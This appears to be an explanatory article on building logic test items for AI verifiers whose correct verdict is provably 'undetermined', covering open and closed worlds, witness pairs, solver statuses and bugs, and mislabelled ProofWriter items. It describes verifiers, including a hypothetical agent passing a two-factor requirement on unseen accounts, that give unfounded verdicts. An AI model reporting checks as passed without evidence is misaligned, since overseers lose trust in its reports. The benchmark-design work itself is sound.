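# Test items for AI verifiers that are provably undeterminable from the facts shown

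## What it means for a check to be undeterminable from the facts shown

A verifier is a person or program that checks whether a system meets a stated requirement. Language models now do some of this checking, often with only part of the evidence, such as a few of the log files, one branch of the code, or half of the accounts. If that evidence doesn't establish whether the system meets the requirement, the correct answer is "cannot be determined". Researchers can test whether a verifier will give that answer by using items for which a logic program has proved that no other answer is right.

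Suppose an AI agent must confirm that every administrator account at a company uses two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, along with a password. The company has 40 administrator accounts, but the agent has permission to read the settings of only 20. It finds two-factor login switched on in all 20. It still has no basis for reporting "requirement met", because the other 20 accounts may all use two-factor login or at least one may not, and nothing the agent has read distinguishes the two cases.

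### The verification item and its verdicts

A verification item consists of shown facts, a property to check and a correct verdict. The shown facts are everything the verifier receives, including any rules; what it does not receive is withheld. To define the verdicts one needs the idea of a world, which is one complete assignment of truth values: in the example, a list that gives "on" or "off" for each of the 40 accounts. (Logicians call this a model, a word that here always means a language model.) Facts entail a statement if the statement is true in every world in which the facts are true. With F for the shown facts and P for the property, the verdicts are:

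- true, if F entails P;
- false, if F entails the negation of P;
- undetermined, if F entails neither.

Forty accounts that are each on or off make 2⁴⁰ possible worlds, about 1.1 trillion. The agent's 20 observations leave 2²⁰ of them, or 1,048,576, and the property is true in exactly one. This count doesn't measure how probable the property is, and an auditor who knows the company is strict might reasonably bet on that one world. The check is still undeterminable, because the shown facts alone don't establish whether the property is true.

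Datasets label the third verdict Unknown, Uncertain or Neutral, and some define it through proofs instead of worlds. *ROBUSTLR* (Sanyal, Liao and Ren, 2022), a test of logical reasoning in language models, labels a statement True when it is provable, False when its negation is provable, and Unknown when neither is. The two definitions agree for first-order logic, the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", because a statement can be proved from the facts exactly when the facts entail it.

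An item can be determined even when some facts are withheld. If one of the 20 visible accounts lacked two-factor login, the verdict would be false regardless of the hidden accounts. If the shown facts included the rule that the system grants administrator rights only to accounts with two-factor login, the verdict would be true even though 20 accounts remained hidden. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), which tests whether multimodal language models can use the spatial facts they report, applies the same principle to its Unknown label. A missing link between two facts does not justify the label if the permitted rules decide the claim by another route.

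Auditing software has to combine such verdicts over many checks. *AIREP* (2026), a protocol for recording evidence about the decisions of AI systems, marks the summary as a failure if any check fails, as incomplete if none fails but some check is missing or indeterminate, and as satisfied otherwise. If nobody has supplied a list of the intended targets, coverage stays "not evaluated", because a set of complete groups does not prove that every target is among them. An agent that had read all 40 accounts without knowing there were only 40 would be in that position.

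An unfounded verdict is an answer of "true" or "false" on an undetermined item. The agent that certifies all 40 accounts gives the most dangerous kind, because it passes a requirement that its observations do not cover. Undeterminable items are meant to expose unfounded verdicts. The opposite error, over-abstention, is an answer of "undetermined" on an item that the shown facts settle. A verifier that always answered "undetermined" would give no unfounded verdicts, so a useful test also needs settled items.

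Some working tools already report the third verdict. Broadcom's *Results Reported by the Scanner*, documentation for a compliance scanner, lists Unknown and Not Checked beside Pass and Fail. *Operational Identity* (2026), on audits of whether software follows its own declared rules for treating two records as the same, explains why such results should be kept separate from passes. Privacy, security and trade-secret restrictions frequently stop an audit from reaching a decision, and if those cases were grouped with the passes, a system that nobody can examine could be presented as one that conforms.

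Zhu and Chang (2026) point out in *A Verifier Can Leak the Answer* that an agent tested in a simulator may never enter the situation that a requirement is about. Reporting failure in that case confuses a lack of evidence with a lack of ability, and they consider reporting success worse. Their own verifier, built for a simulated agent that acts under changing demand and inventory, gives no diagnosis unless the agent has visited the relevant component often enough. It withheld a diagnosis for 17 of 72 units at the first gate. This threshold on the amount of data guards against judging from too little evidence, but it does not prove that the evidence leaves the question open.

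Giving verifiers a third option also doesn't ensure that they use it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, had a panel of three language models judge claims, with "not enough information" among the permitted answers. Thirty-five of the claims had that label in the dataset, and the panel judged 6 of them supported or refuted.

### Open and closed worlds

Whether a statement comes out undetermined depends on how one treats silence. Raymond Reiter, a computer scientist, described the two conventions in a workshop paper that appeared in print in 1978. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, uses a database of four teachers (a, b, c and d) and three students (A, B and C), with four entries:

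- a teaches A
- a teaches B
- b teaches B
- c teaches C

No entry says whether c teaches B, so the answer depends on which assumption we apply to the same text. Under the closed-world assumption, a statement that we cannot derive is false, so c does not teach B. Under the open-world assumption, a statement that nobody has made or derived may be true or false, so the answer is "undetermined".

Reiter's example also shows why database designers like the closed world. Twelve pairs of teacher and student are possible, but only four occur. An open-world database would have to store eight negative entries as well as the four positive ones to rule out the other pairs. In most real databases the imbalance is far greater. An airline lists the flights it runs, and a traveller who finds no entry for a flight from Vancouver to Toulouse rightly concludes that it does not exist. As Reiter notes, the closed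 world presumes total knowledge about the domain, so it leaves no gaps and no verdict can be undetermined. Every item whose correct answer is "undetermined" therefore presupposes the open world, and a fair test has to state this assumption to the verifier.

The closed-world assumption, which treats anything unrecorded as false, misleads a verifier with a partial view, and the verdict it produces depends on how the records are kept. Suppose the company's log lists accounts that use two-factor login. The 20 hidden accounts are missing from the agent's copy, so under this assumption they lack two-factor login and the requirement comes out false. Suppose instead that the log lists violations. The agent's copy contains none, so under the same assumption there are none and the requirement comes out true. The agent knows equally little in both cases. A verifier that passes a requirement because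 it found no violation is reasoning as in the second case, without any assurance that the log is complete.

The closed-world assumption can lead to a contradiction. For example, a note might state that either Ann's account or Ben's is exempt from two-factor login, without specifying which. Neither exemption can be derived, so both are treated as false, which contradicts the note. Reiter gives the abstract form of this case. Under the open-world assumption, there is no contradiction because each exemption is undetermined, even though the shown facts mention both.

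The choice of convention also affects the correct labels in tests of language models. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) presents collections of short English rulebases under each assumption. When neither a statement nor its negation can be proved, the correct label under the open-world assumption is Unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, it is False for a positive statement and True for a negated one.

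It is easy to make the same mistake with rules as with lists. In an example from Sanyal and colleagues, Charlie is tall, and Erin is kind if Charlie is tall, so Erin is kind. If the condition is changed to "tall and round", whether Erin is kind becomes Unknown. It stays Unknown even if we add that Charlie is not round, because the rule gives only one sufficient condition for Erin to be kind, and she could still be kind for some other reason.

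### Hard, ambiguous, contradictory and undecidable items

Whether an item is undetermined depends only on the item, while its difficulty also depends on who attempts it. Some undetermined items are easy. One in *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) states that some students study every night and that Maria is a student, which leaves open whether Maria studies every night. Conversely, if a property follows from the shown facts, the correct verdict is still "true" even when the reasoning is too long for a given verifier to complete. Language models do confuse the two. In *QMFOL* (2026), a benchmark of generated logic problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-High answered Unknown on 5.7% of the items whose correct answer was False, and most errors on the True items came from reasoning that stopped short. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) trains models to use one tag for problems that have no solution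 and another for problems beyond their own capacity. A verifier that gives up on a long proof should say that it gave up, because reporting "undetermined" would be over-abstaining.

A requirement is ambiguous when its wording allows more than one reading. Suppose the agent sees that all 40 accounts have two-factor login switched on, but one user has a standing permission to skip the second step. The requirement that every account "use" two-factor login holds if "use" means "have it switched on" and fails if it means "be unable to log in without it". More facts about the accounts would not settle which reading is meant; someone has to define "use". In practice, a verifier may reasonably treat ambiguity like missing evidence, and *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) prompts a language model to count both missing and ambiguous evidence as UNKNOWN. But a test item has no single correct verdict to score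 against until its author specifies which reading applies.

If one log shows account 7 with two-factor login and another shows the same account without it, the shown facts contradict each other. No world satisfies them, so by the definition of entailment they entail every statement, including both the property and its negation. The facts of an undetermined item entail neither, so an item's maker must check that the shown facts are all true in at least one world. The unsolvable problems in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* contain inconsistencies, so they are contradictory rather than undetermined. Ordinary evidence is looser than logic, but Xu similarly distinguishes insufficient from conflicting evidence by asking what would repair each. More retrieval may fix insufficient evidence, but it doesn't resolve a conflict when both sides have already been shown.

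In the theory of computation, an infinite family of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single algorithm answers every question in it correctly. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that it is undecidable. A single verification item can't be undecidable in this sense, because a program that only prints the right verdict answers it. Logicians also call a single statement "undecidable" when a set of axioms neither proves nor refutes it, though many prefer "independent". This second sense matches "undetermined", with the shown facts as the axioms. The computational sense still matters in practice because entailment in first-order logic is undecidable in general, so a program that tries to settle an item may run forever.

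### From an annotator's label to a proof

Fact-checking datasets have long included labels such as "not enough information", which annotators assign by judgement when they have read the evidence and found nothing that supports or refutes the claim. But failing to find something doesn't prove that it isn't there. A logic text from the University of Texas at Austin rejects "I tried to find one but I couldn't" as a proof technique, except in a closed world where all the relevant facts are explicitly present. An annotator might read 20 pages of account settings, miss the line that restricts administrator rights to accounts with two-factor login, and label an item "not enough information" when its correct verdict is "true".

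A second annotator helps only to a degree, because two people can overlook the same line. Agreement figures may also be too coarse to show how reliable this particular label is. For AVeriTeC, the fact-checking dataset from which Xu took the 35 claims, the published agreement between annotators is 0.619 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and Xu points out that nobody has broken it down by verdict. So when a language model answers "true" on an item labelled as lacking evidence, a tester cannot tell from the label whether the model gave an unfounded verdict or found evidence the annotator missed.

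A proof removes that doubt by replacing the failed search with something one can inspect. Facts entail a property only if the property holds in every world where the facts are true. One world where the facts are true but the property is false therefore shows that the property cannot be derived from them. A world where the facts and the property are both true shows the same for the property's negation. In the accounts example, all 40 accounts are switched on in one world and 39 in the other. Together these worlds form a witness pair, which can be checked without trusting whoever produced it.

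A solver, a program that searches for proofs or satisfying worlds, can look for such a pair automatically. Solvers work on logical formulas, so an item in English first needs a formalisation, a set of formulas that represent its sentences. The resulting guarantee covers the formulas and applies to the English only as far as they capture its meaning.

A program that stops without an answer has not proved that a claim is undeterminable, and neither has a person who does the same. For each Unknown claim, *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* records the decisive evidence that is missing, one way of completing the facts that makes the claim true, and another that makes it false. It does not run every claim through a general-purpose solver. When the production of an item fails, it discards the item rather than relabeling it Unknown.

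## How a solver certifies that neither answer follows

A tester finds a witness pair by asking a solver whether any world satisfies the shown facts F together with the property P, and then whether any world satisfies F together with the negation of P. A set of formulas is satisfiable if at least one world makes all of them true, and unsatisfiable otherwise. In the accounts example, both sets are satisfiable, and the solver returns a world for each. These two worlds are the witness pair.

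### Two queries and four outcomes

The two results together determine the verdict. *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of more than 30,000 logic items whose four labels match the four combinations of results.

| F with P | F with not-P | Verdict | LogicNLI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| satisfiable | unsatisfiable | true | Entailment |
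| unsatisfiable | satisfiable | false | Contradiction |
| satisfiable | satisfiable | undetermined | Neutral |
| unsatisfiable | unsatisfiable | none, because the facts contradict each other | Paradox |

The verdict is "true" if no world satisfies F with not-P, because P is then true in every world where F is true, which is the definition of entailment. One LogicNLI item is an example of the verdict "false". Its facts are that Harold is distinct, that Alan is grieving if anyone is distinct, that Harold is alive exactly when Alan is grieving, and that nobody who is alive is grieving. The property is "Harold is grieving". It follows from the facts that Alan is grieving, so Harold is alive and therefore not grieving. The verdict is "false" because no world satisfies the facts together with the property.

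LogicNLI's labels may disagree with the results of the two queries, because Tian and colleagues define the labels by what one can derive and consider only reasoning "from cause to effect". Suppose that everyone who is not good is round, and that Bob is not round. No rule applies forward to the fact that Bob is not round, so a forward-only procedure would label "Bob is good" Neutral. But if Bob were not good, he would be round, which contradicts the facts, so the two queries together return "true". Anyone who produces labels by chaining rules forward has to exclude such cases.

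Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, use a version of the procedure to check the reasoning steps that language models write. Their tool translates each step into logic and passes it to Vampire, a theorem prover, which tries to prove both the step and its negation. The tool labels the step True if Vampire proves only the step, False if it proves only the negation, and Unknown if it proves neither. If Vampire proves both, the tool returns an error. Zheng and colleagues assume that when neither is proved, both are satisfiable, which is correct only if the prover has finished both searches.

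### Why the facts must be consistent

A tester who runs only one query can mistake contradictory facts for a proof. For example, if two logs contain contradictory entries for account 7, the facts F are unsatisfiable together with not-P, and a tester who stops there will conclude P, that every administrator uses two-factor login.

The "proof" takes two steps. One log shows that account 7 has two-factor login, so account 7 has it or all 40 accounts do. The other log shows that account 7 doesn't have it, so all 40 accounts must. The same two steps would "prove" any other sentence.

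*Testing a Saturation-Based Theorem Prover* (Reger, Suda and Voronkov, 2017) describes a bug found while developing the theorem prover Vampire. One of its axioms should have stated that the absolute value of −x is x whenever x is zero or more. The developers left out a negation sign, so the axiom applied to negative numbers instead and made the absolute value of 1 equal to −1. Vampire could then derive a contradiction from its own axioms without using the problem. The bug survived for some time because the test set contained no unprovable statement that used this axiom. The developers have since added a check that a proof contains formulas from the input.

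Running both queries guards against inconsistent facts. If either query returns a world, that world satisfies the facts, so the facts are consistent. Both queries return a world for an undetermined item, so it needs no separate consistency check.

### A worked example: is Dave rough?

A small theory in the appendix to *ProofWriter* is short enough to work by hand. It has four facts: Anne is white, Charlie is young, Dave is round, and Erin is quiet. It has six rules, of which the last repeats the third:

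1. Anyone rough and young is blue.
2. Anyone rough and white is smart.
3. Anyone smart is rough.
4. Anyone white is smart.
5. Anyone young is smart.
6. Anyone smart is rough.

The property is "Dave is rough". The solver builds world A by starting from the facts and applying the rules until they yield nothing new. Anne is white, so she is smart (rule 4) and therefore rough (rule 3). Charlie is young, so he is smart (rule 5) and therefore rough (rule 3), and since he is both rough and young, he is blue (rule 1). No rule applies to Dave, who is only round, or to Erin, who is only quiet. In world A, the facts and these conclusions are true and all other statements are false, so Dave is not rough.

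World B is identical except that Dave is rough. The rules need checking again only for him:

| Rule | Dave in world A (round) | Dave in world B (round and rough) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. rough and young → blue | satisfied: he is not rough | satisfied: he is not young |
| 2. rough and white → smart | satisfied: he is not rough | satisfied: he is not white |
| 3 and 6. smart → rough | satisfied: he is not smart | satisfied: he is not smart |
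| 4. white → smart | satisfied: he is not white | satisfied: he is not white |
| 5. young → smart | satisfied: he is not young | satisfied: he is not young |

A rule is satisfied whenever its condition is false, and in both worlds every condition is false for Dave and Erin. Anne meets the conditions of rules 2, 3, 4 and 6, Charlie meets those of rules 1, 3, 5 and 6, and each has what those rules require. All four facts are also true in both worlds, so A and B form a witness pair and the verdict is "undetermined".

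These two worlds are the certificate, and anyone can check them by hand. The most likely mistake is to read rule 3 backwards and conclude that if Dave is rough, he must be smart.

No positive statement, such as "Dave is rough", can be proved false from the same theory, because every fact and rule would hold if all four people had all seven attributes. To include positive statements with the verdict "false" under the open-world assumption, a dataset needs some negative facts or rules with negative conclusions. Tafjord and colleagues keep both in the open-world version of their dataset.

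In the appendix, the theory illustrates a different task, naming every fact that would, if added alone, make the property provable. The printed answer lists "Dave is young" and "Dave is smart" but omits "Dave is white", which also works because rule 4 would make him smart and rule 3 would then make him rough.

### Which items a solver can settle

The Dave theory has four people and seven attributes, so it has 28 yes-or-no questions and 2²⁸ (268,435,456) worlds. A program could check them all. A solver can in principle always settle both queries for any item with a fixed, finite list of yes-or-no questions, so computer scientists call such problems decidable.

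*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) uses a law-school admission puzzle. Six technicians each repair at least one of three types of machine, so there are 18 yes-or-no questions and 262,144 worlds. Only 24 worlds satisfy the puzzle's conditions. Urma repairs radios in all 24 but televisions in only 12, so "Urma repairs radios" is true and "Urma repairs televisions" is undetermined.

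SAT solvers, which handle formulas built from yes-or-no variables, usually rule out large groups of worlds at once instead of trying every one. The problem is still hard in the worst case, but according to *Machine-Assisted Proofs (ICM 2018 Panel)* (2018), a discussion among mathematicians, these programs can solve formulas with millions of variables.

First-order logic is harder because a world must also specify which individuals exist, and there may be infinitely many. Vampire and similar provers work by refutation. They combine F with not-P, rewrite the result in a standard form, and keep adding consequences. If they reach a contradiction, F entails P. As Reger and colleagues explain, a prover that never postpones a necessary step indefinitely will find a contradiction if one exists, but nobody can give an upper limit on how long that will take. If F does not entail P, the prover may run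 forever.

In first-order logic, a complete search procedure eventually finds a proof of any property that follows, but no program can confirm in finite time every case where a property does not follow. If one could, we could run it alongside the proof search, and one of the two would always finish. That would decide entailment in first-order logic, which is impossible. A solver can still certify many individual failures of entailment, in several ways.

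**Finite-model finders**, such as Mace4 and Paradox, search for an explicit world. They fix the number of individuals, look for a world of that size, and try a larger size if there is none. Each size is a finite problem, which Paradox passes to a SAT solver. If a finite world exists, the search will find one given enough time and memory, and a reader can check the output.

**Saturation** occurs when a prover has added every consequence that could matter without reaching a contradiction. Under certain conditions, this proves that F doesn't entail P. But the prover Vampire uses shortcuts that break those conditions, such as discarding some premises or deleting formulas when time is short. It then has to return Unknown, because saturation no longer proves that P doesn't follow. If its developers have wrongly judged a shortcut harmless, Vampire can report that a provable statement is not a theorem.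 When Reger and colleagues wrote, they could check Vampire's proofs but not its saturated sets, so a saturated set is a weaker certificate than a written-out world.

**Decidable fragments** are parts of first-order logic in which a solver can always settle the question. The Dave theory belongs to one because its rules are all about "anyone" and never introduce a new person. If we remove everyone except the four named people from a world that satisfies the theory, every rule still holds for those who remain. The smaller world therefore satisfies the theory too, so it is enough to search the 2²⁸ worlds that contain only those four people. This argument fails for a rule such as "every account has an approver", because removing people might remove the approver. Another fragment allows "some" as freely as "anyone", but only with properties of single individuals, such as "is rough", and not with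 relations such as "approves". With seven properties, a solver never needs to check worlds with more than 128 individuals.

Finite-model finders cannot certify some undetermined items. Suppose the shown facts about a log are that no entry is later than itself, and that if one entry is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third. The property is that the log has a last entry, meaning one with no entry later than it. Every finite log with at least one entry has a last entry, because moving from entry to later entry never returns to the same place and must eventually stop. An endless log with entries 1, 2, 3 and so on has none. The property is therefore undetermined, but a finite-model finder will search forever for a log without a last entry.

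A person can certify this item by describing the endless log and arguing that it satisfies the facts, though a program can't check infinitely many entries one at a time. Real logs are finite, so the item's author may well have intended "true". First-order logic can't express "there are finitely many entries", but the author can state a maximum number. If the shown facts include that limit, the property follows and the search is finite.

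### Why a timeout is not a certificate

Theorem provers report their results in a shared vocabulary, which keeps a failure to find a proof apart from a demonstration that none exists. Sutcliffe (2008), in *The SZS Ontologies for Automated Reasoning Software*, set out these terms, and the TPTP library (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers) maintains the current list. TPTP's *SZS Ontology* defines dozens of statuses, of which six matter most here:

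| Status | What the software has established | What a tester may conclude about P |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | P is true in every world that satisfies F | true, provided F is consistent |
| CounterSatisfiable | some world satisfies F with not-P | false or undetermined |
| NoConsequence | some world satisfies F with P, and another satisfies F with not-P | undetermined |
| ContradictoryAxioms | no world satisfies F | nothing until someone repairs the facts |
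| GaveUp | nothing; the software stopped of its own accord | nothing |
| Timeout | nothing; the time limit ran out | nothing |

NoConsequence means exactly "undetermined", but it isn't among the statuses TPTP recommends for everyday reporting. For a problem with a property to prove, the recommended reports of success are Theorem, ContradictoryAxioms and CounterSatisfiable. CounterSatisfiable means only that P does not follow, so a tester who receives it has to run the prover again on not-P. If that run also returns CounterSatisfiable, the two results together amount to NoConsequence.

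A prover can report the status CounterSatisfiable without producing a world. Sutcliffe and Schulz, who describe TPTP's collection of worlds, note that a proof of not-P can also justify that status. A tester who wants a witness pair should therefore have the software output the worlds as well as the status.

The two kinds of result are easy to confuse because both are called "Unknown". *ProofWriter* uses the word to mean that neither answer follows from an item's facts and rules. In TPTP's list, it means that nobody has established the answer. Vampire returns Unknown for reasons that include running out of time or memory. A program that copies Vampire's output into a dataset's Unknown column will therefore label some items "undetermined" only because their proofs were too long for Vampire to finish.

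A test of Z3, a widely used solver from Microsoft, gives an idea of how many such errors could result. Z3's *TPTP Integration Test Report* (2026) covers a new component that lets Z3 read TPTP files. The developers ran Z3 with this component on 500 randomly selected problems, with a limit of five seconds each. It gave 219 correct answers, 15 wrong ones and no answer on the other 266. The test stopped Z3 at the time limit in 25 of those cases, and in another 38 Z3 reached its limit and crashed instead of reporting Timeout. Most of the rest were files that the component couldn't read properly. One of them contains the problem of proving that 31 is not equal to 12, and a labelling program that treated every missing proof as "undetermined" would have given it that label.

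These figures describe one unfinished component on a mixed set of problems, a large share of them arithmetic, so they are weak evidence of Z3's reliability on simple rulebases. Raza and Milic-Frayling used Z3 on five reasoning datasets, including *ProofWriter*, and observed no failures due to the solver. Timeouts should be rare on items as small as these, but when one occurs, it is safest to discard the item or allow more time.

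### When the solver is wrong

Even a definite answer can be wrong, because solvers are large programs with bugs. The solver Vampire had about 194,000 lines of code in 2017. In a 2016 competition for SMT solvers, which combine yes-or-no reasoning with theories such as arithmetic, entrants returned conflicting results 603 times on 73 problems. Reger and colleagues report that three faulty solvers caused all these conflicts.

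Researchers look for such bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on large numbers of generated inputs. *Once4All* (2025) describes a fuzzer that found 43 developer-confirmed bugs in Z3 and cvc5, another SMT solver. Most were crashes, which are harmless here as long as nobody counts a crash as a verdict. Six were invalid-model bugs, in which the solver returns a world that doesn't satisfy the formulas, and four were soundness bugs, in which its verdict is wrong. Three of the Z3 bugs had gone unnoticed for more than six years. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), fuzzing also exposed errors in commercial programs that chip makers trust to confirm that a circuit matches its specification.

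A solver bug can also look like an improvement. Vampire's developers once introduced a faster way of translating formulas that contain "some". In certain cases it dropped dependencies between choices, much like translating "every account has an owner who has a manager" as "every account has an owner, and the same manager manages all of them". The altered facts implied more than the originals and were often slightly easier to prove things from. Vampire's performance improved, as the developers had expected, and they discovered the mistake only while inspecting a proof for another reason. A bug like this can make a solver label an undetermined item "true".

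A common safeguard is to compare a solver's answers with known ones. *Reset Early, Reset Often, Eliminate Models* (2026) does this for a new prover, which reported no proof for any of the 2,199 problems that TPTP lists as having none. The paper calls this a useful check but not a demonstration of soundness. The comparison also doesn't help with a new item, because its answer isn't known yet.

Checking the witness pair does help with a new item. A separate program reads the formulas and the two worlds, then checks that every fact and rule holds in both worlds and that P is true in one and false in the other. For the Dave item, it checks four facts and 24 rule applications in each world (six rules for each of four people). If both finite worlds pass, the verdict is right for these formulas, even if the solver that found them has bugs. If a world fails, the tester discards the item. The Z3 report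 attributes its wrong answers to incorrect worlds that the solver apparently returned, in some cases for statements that are provable. Evaluating the facts in such a world would expose the error.

"True" and "false" are harder to certify because each depends on one query being unsatisfiable, which no single world can show. The solver has to supply a proof, and someone has to check it. The mathematicians' panel reported in 2018 that most SAT solvers had begun to output a trace of their reasoning, which other programs can verify. *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving* (2009) presents one such checker, SHRUTI, and a proof that it never accepts a satisfiable formula as unsatisfiable. When SHRUTI rejects a trace, the solver's answer may still be right, because the mistake may be only in the trace. For first-order proofs, Vampire can write out each step as a small problem for an independent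 prover, and proof assistants such as Lean check every step with a small trusted core.

A witness pair is two worlds that fit the facts, with the statement true in one and false in the other. When both worlds are finite and small, "undetermined" is the easiest verdict to check, but dataset makers have often treated it as the awkward one. Tian and colleagues removed Neutral items from their test of whether language models reason along the right path, because those items have no proofs. Zheng and colleagues left *ProofWriter*'s Unknown items out of their benchmark because of "unclear entailment". *Reasoning Core* (2025), a generator of training problems, labels its logic items with a theorem prover and supplies formal proofs with them. A neutral item has no proof of the statement or its negation, but it could come with a witness pair instead.

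The checker has to be independent of the solver, including in the code that reads its input. An early version of Vampire's arithmetic read −t as t − (−t), which is 2t. A checker that used the same code to read its input would have evaluated the wrong formula and accepted a world that the original facts rule out.

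## Generating items from rules and templates

Translating an item's English into formulas for a solver is error-prone even when the sentences are simple. In tests by Raza and Milic-Frayling, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 merged "Gary is nice" and "Gary is kind" into a single formula and translated "Fiona is quiet" as its negation. Some dataset makers avoid this by having a program write the formulas first and then fill in sentence templates, so every item has an exact formalisation.

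*ProofWriter* is a widely used dataset of this kind, and at least a third of its open-world questions are labeled Unknown. However, the labels come from applying rules forward, which on some items gives a different verdict from a solver's two queries.

### From RuleTaker to ProofWriter

ProofWriter grew out of RuleTaker, which Peter Clark, Oyvind Tafjord and Kyle Richardson published in 2020 to test whether language models can reason from rules stated in English. RuleTaker makes the closed-world assumption, so its only labels are True and False. Tafjord and colleagues kept its design and added an open-world version with Unknown as a third label. The open-world items come about in five steps:

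1. A program generates a small random theory (a set of facts and rules) in a formal rule language called Datalog. Each rule has one or more conditions and one conclusion, and applies either to a named individual or to anyone.
2. The program applies the rules to the facts until nothing new follows, and records every proof of every conclusion. Some questions have more than 3,000 proofs.
3. It chooses statements to ask about, some of them negated, so that the labels are roughly balanced and the proofs vary in length.
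4. It labels a statement True if the statement is among the facts and conclusions, False if the statement's negation is among them, and Unknown otherwise.
5. It turns everything into English with templates.

An example from Tafjord and colleagues includes the facts that Erin is young, Charlie is big, Dave is white and Charlie is blue, along with these rules:

- If someone is young and not kind then they are big.
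- If someone is blue then they are kind.
- Kind people are young.
- If someone is big and young then they are quiet.

"Charlie is quiet" is True, and the proof takes three steps. Charlie is blue, so he is kind; he is kind, so he is young; he is big and young, so he is quiet. "Dave is quiet" is Unknown, because no rule applies to someone who is only white.

Erin's case depends on how one reads "not kind". RuleTaker uses negation as failure, which treats "not kind" as satisfied whenever "kind" can't be proved. Nothing proves that Erin is kind, so she counts as not kind, which makes her big and therefore quiet. In the open-world version, "not kind" has to be stated or derived. Here it is neither, so the rule doesn't apply and "Erin is quiet" becomes Unknown. This label is correct because the facts and rules allow a world where Erin is kind, not big and not quiet, and another where she is kind,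 big and quiet.

RuleTaker had three problems that needed fixing before Tafjord and colleagues could extend it. Some theories contained negated facts, which are redundant when anything unproved counts as false. Others had rules such as "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy", which Datalog forbids. A bug had also let through theories with loops in their negations. For example, if Bob is blue when he is not red, and red when he is not blue, negation as failure allows him to be either blue or red, and the theory provides no basis for choosing between them.

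Tafjord and colleagues excluded such loops from the open-world version too, although they cause no problems there. With ordinary negation, the two rules mean that Bob is red or blue (or both), and each colour is undetermined. Excluding the loops removes a natural source of undetermined items in which the facts shown constrain the property considerably without determining it.

The open-world version has five main sets, named after the largest number of proof steps that any of their questions requires:

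| Set | Theories | Questions | Questions per theory | Average number of conclusions per theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 26,978 | 100,000 | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| D1 | 12,933 | 100,014 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| D2 | 9,033 | 100,010 | 11.1 | 3.1 |
| D3 | 6,940 | 100,036 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| D5 | 4,752 | 100,030 | 21.1 | 9.1 |

The 100,030 questions in D5 rest on only 4,752 theories, so a peculiarity in one theory can affect about 21 questions. The number in a set's name does not measure how hard its Unknown items are, because an Unknown item has no proof with steps to count. RuleTaker still gave unprovable questions a depth, based on the deepest failed search for a proof. Tafjord and colleagues dropped this in most of their analysis and listed the depth as not applicable.

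Template English is repetitive, so RuleTaker's makers also paid crowdworkers to rephrase some of the theories, which produced ParaRules, a collection of about 40,000 questions. One worker rewrote "Bob is cold" as "In the snow sits Bob, crying from being cold", which keeps the fact. But another rewrite turned "Alan is round", "Alan is blue" and "Alan is kind" into "Alan, who is round and also kind, tends to be rather blue". Someone who tends to be blue may not be blue now, so the English no longer matches the formulas. A careful verifier could reasonably answer "undetermined" for "Alan is blue", even though "true" is still the correct label for the formulas.

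### Where the Unknown label falls short of a certificate

Applying rules only forward can miss what the facts entail. Suppose that red things are round and that Bob is not round. "Bob is red" is then false, but ProofWriter's procedure labels it Unknown because it can apply the only rule just to things already known to be red.

The missing step is contraposition, which turns "if red then round" into "if not round then not red". Forward rule application also misses proofs by cases. If red things are heavy and non-red things are heavy too, Bob must be heavy whatever his colour. But the procedure can't apply either rule until it has established whether he is red, so it returns Unknown again.

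The procedure treats "round" and "not round" as unrelated attributes. It never uses the fact that nothing can be both, or that everything must be one or the other. For a theory without negation this makes no difference, and the Unknown labels are correct. This is because such a theory holds in a world where only the facts and the conclusions derived from them are true, and also in a world where every positive statement is true. Any statement the procedure could not settle is true in one of these worlds and false in the other. Errors can arise only in theories that contain a negation, and the dataset needs negation for any positive statement to be False.

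Forward rule application can also overlook a contradiction. Suppose that if Bob is red, he is both round and not round, and that if he is not red, he is both cold and not cold. No world satisfies these rules. But without any starting facts, forward application derives nothing, so it labels every statement about Bob "Unknown". A solver would reveal the contradiction because both of its queries would come back unsatisfiable.

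Raza and Milic-Frayling found the mislabelled items while testing a method for translating English into formulas. A language model, GPT-4 in their main experiment, writes formulas for a problem and concrete examples that should satisfy or violate each rule. If the solver Z3 finds that the formulas and examples agree, the method reports its answer as verified. On 600 open-world questions from D5, it verified 75.2% of its answers, or about 451. Six of the verified answers disagreed with the dataset, which labelled all six questions Unknown when the correct verdict was true or false.

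The shortest to work through has the statement "Gary is nice". Its theory has seven facts and nine rules, but only three sentences matter:

- Gary is not white.
- Nice things are kind.
- Kind things are white.

If Gary were nice, he would be kind, and if he were kind, he would be white. He is not white, so he is not nice, and the correct verdict is "false". ProofWriter's procedure has only one fact about Gary, that he is not white, and derives nothing further about him because none of the nine rules has "not white" as a condition. The theory is consistent, since all its sentences hold in a world where Gary has none of the attributes mentioned, so the verdict doesn't rest on a contradiction.

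The identifiers of all six items mark their theories as containing negation, as expected. GPT-4 wrote the formulas, but Raza and Milic-Frayling also give each argument in English, so a reader can confirm all six without trusting the model or the solver.

The six errors are 1% of the 600 items but a larger share of those labelled Unknown. Tafjord and colleagues describe the labels as evenly divided, but their D5 test set has 8,000 unprovable questions out of about 20,000. If the 600 have a similar make-up, 200 to 240 are labelled Unknown, and the six are 2.5% to 3% of those. This share is a minimum, because the method failed to verify about 149 answers, which may include more errors.

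The 3% error rate matters because it affects verifiers unequally. Only a verifier that uses contraposition will answer "false" for Gary, and a test based on the labels would count that correct answer as an unfounded verdict. Training on these labels would teach a model to abstain too often.

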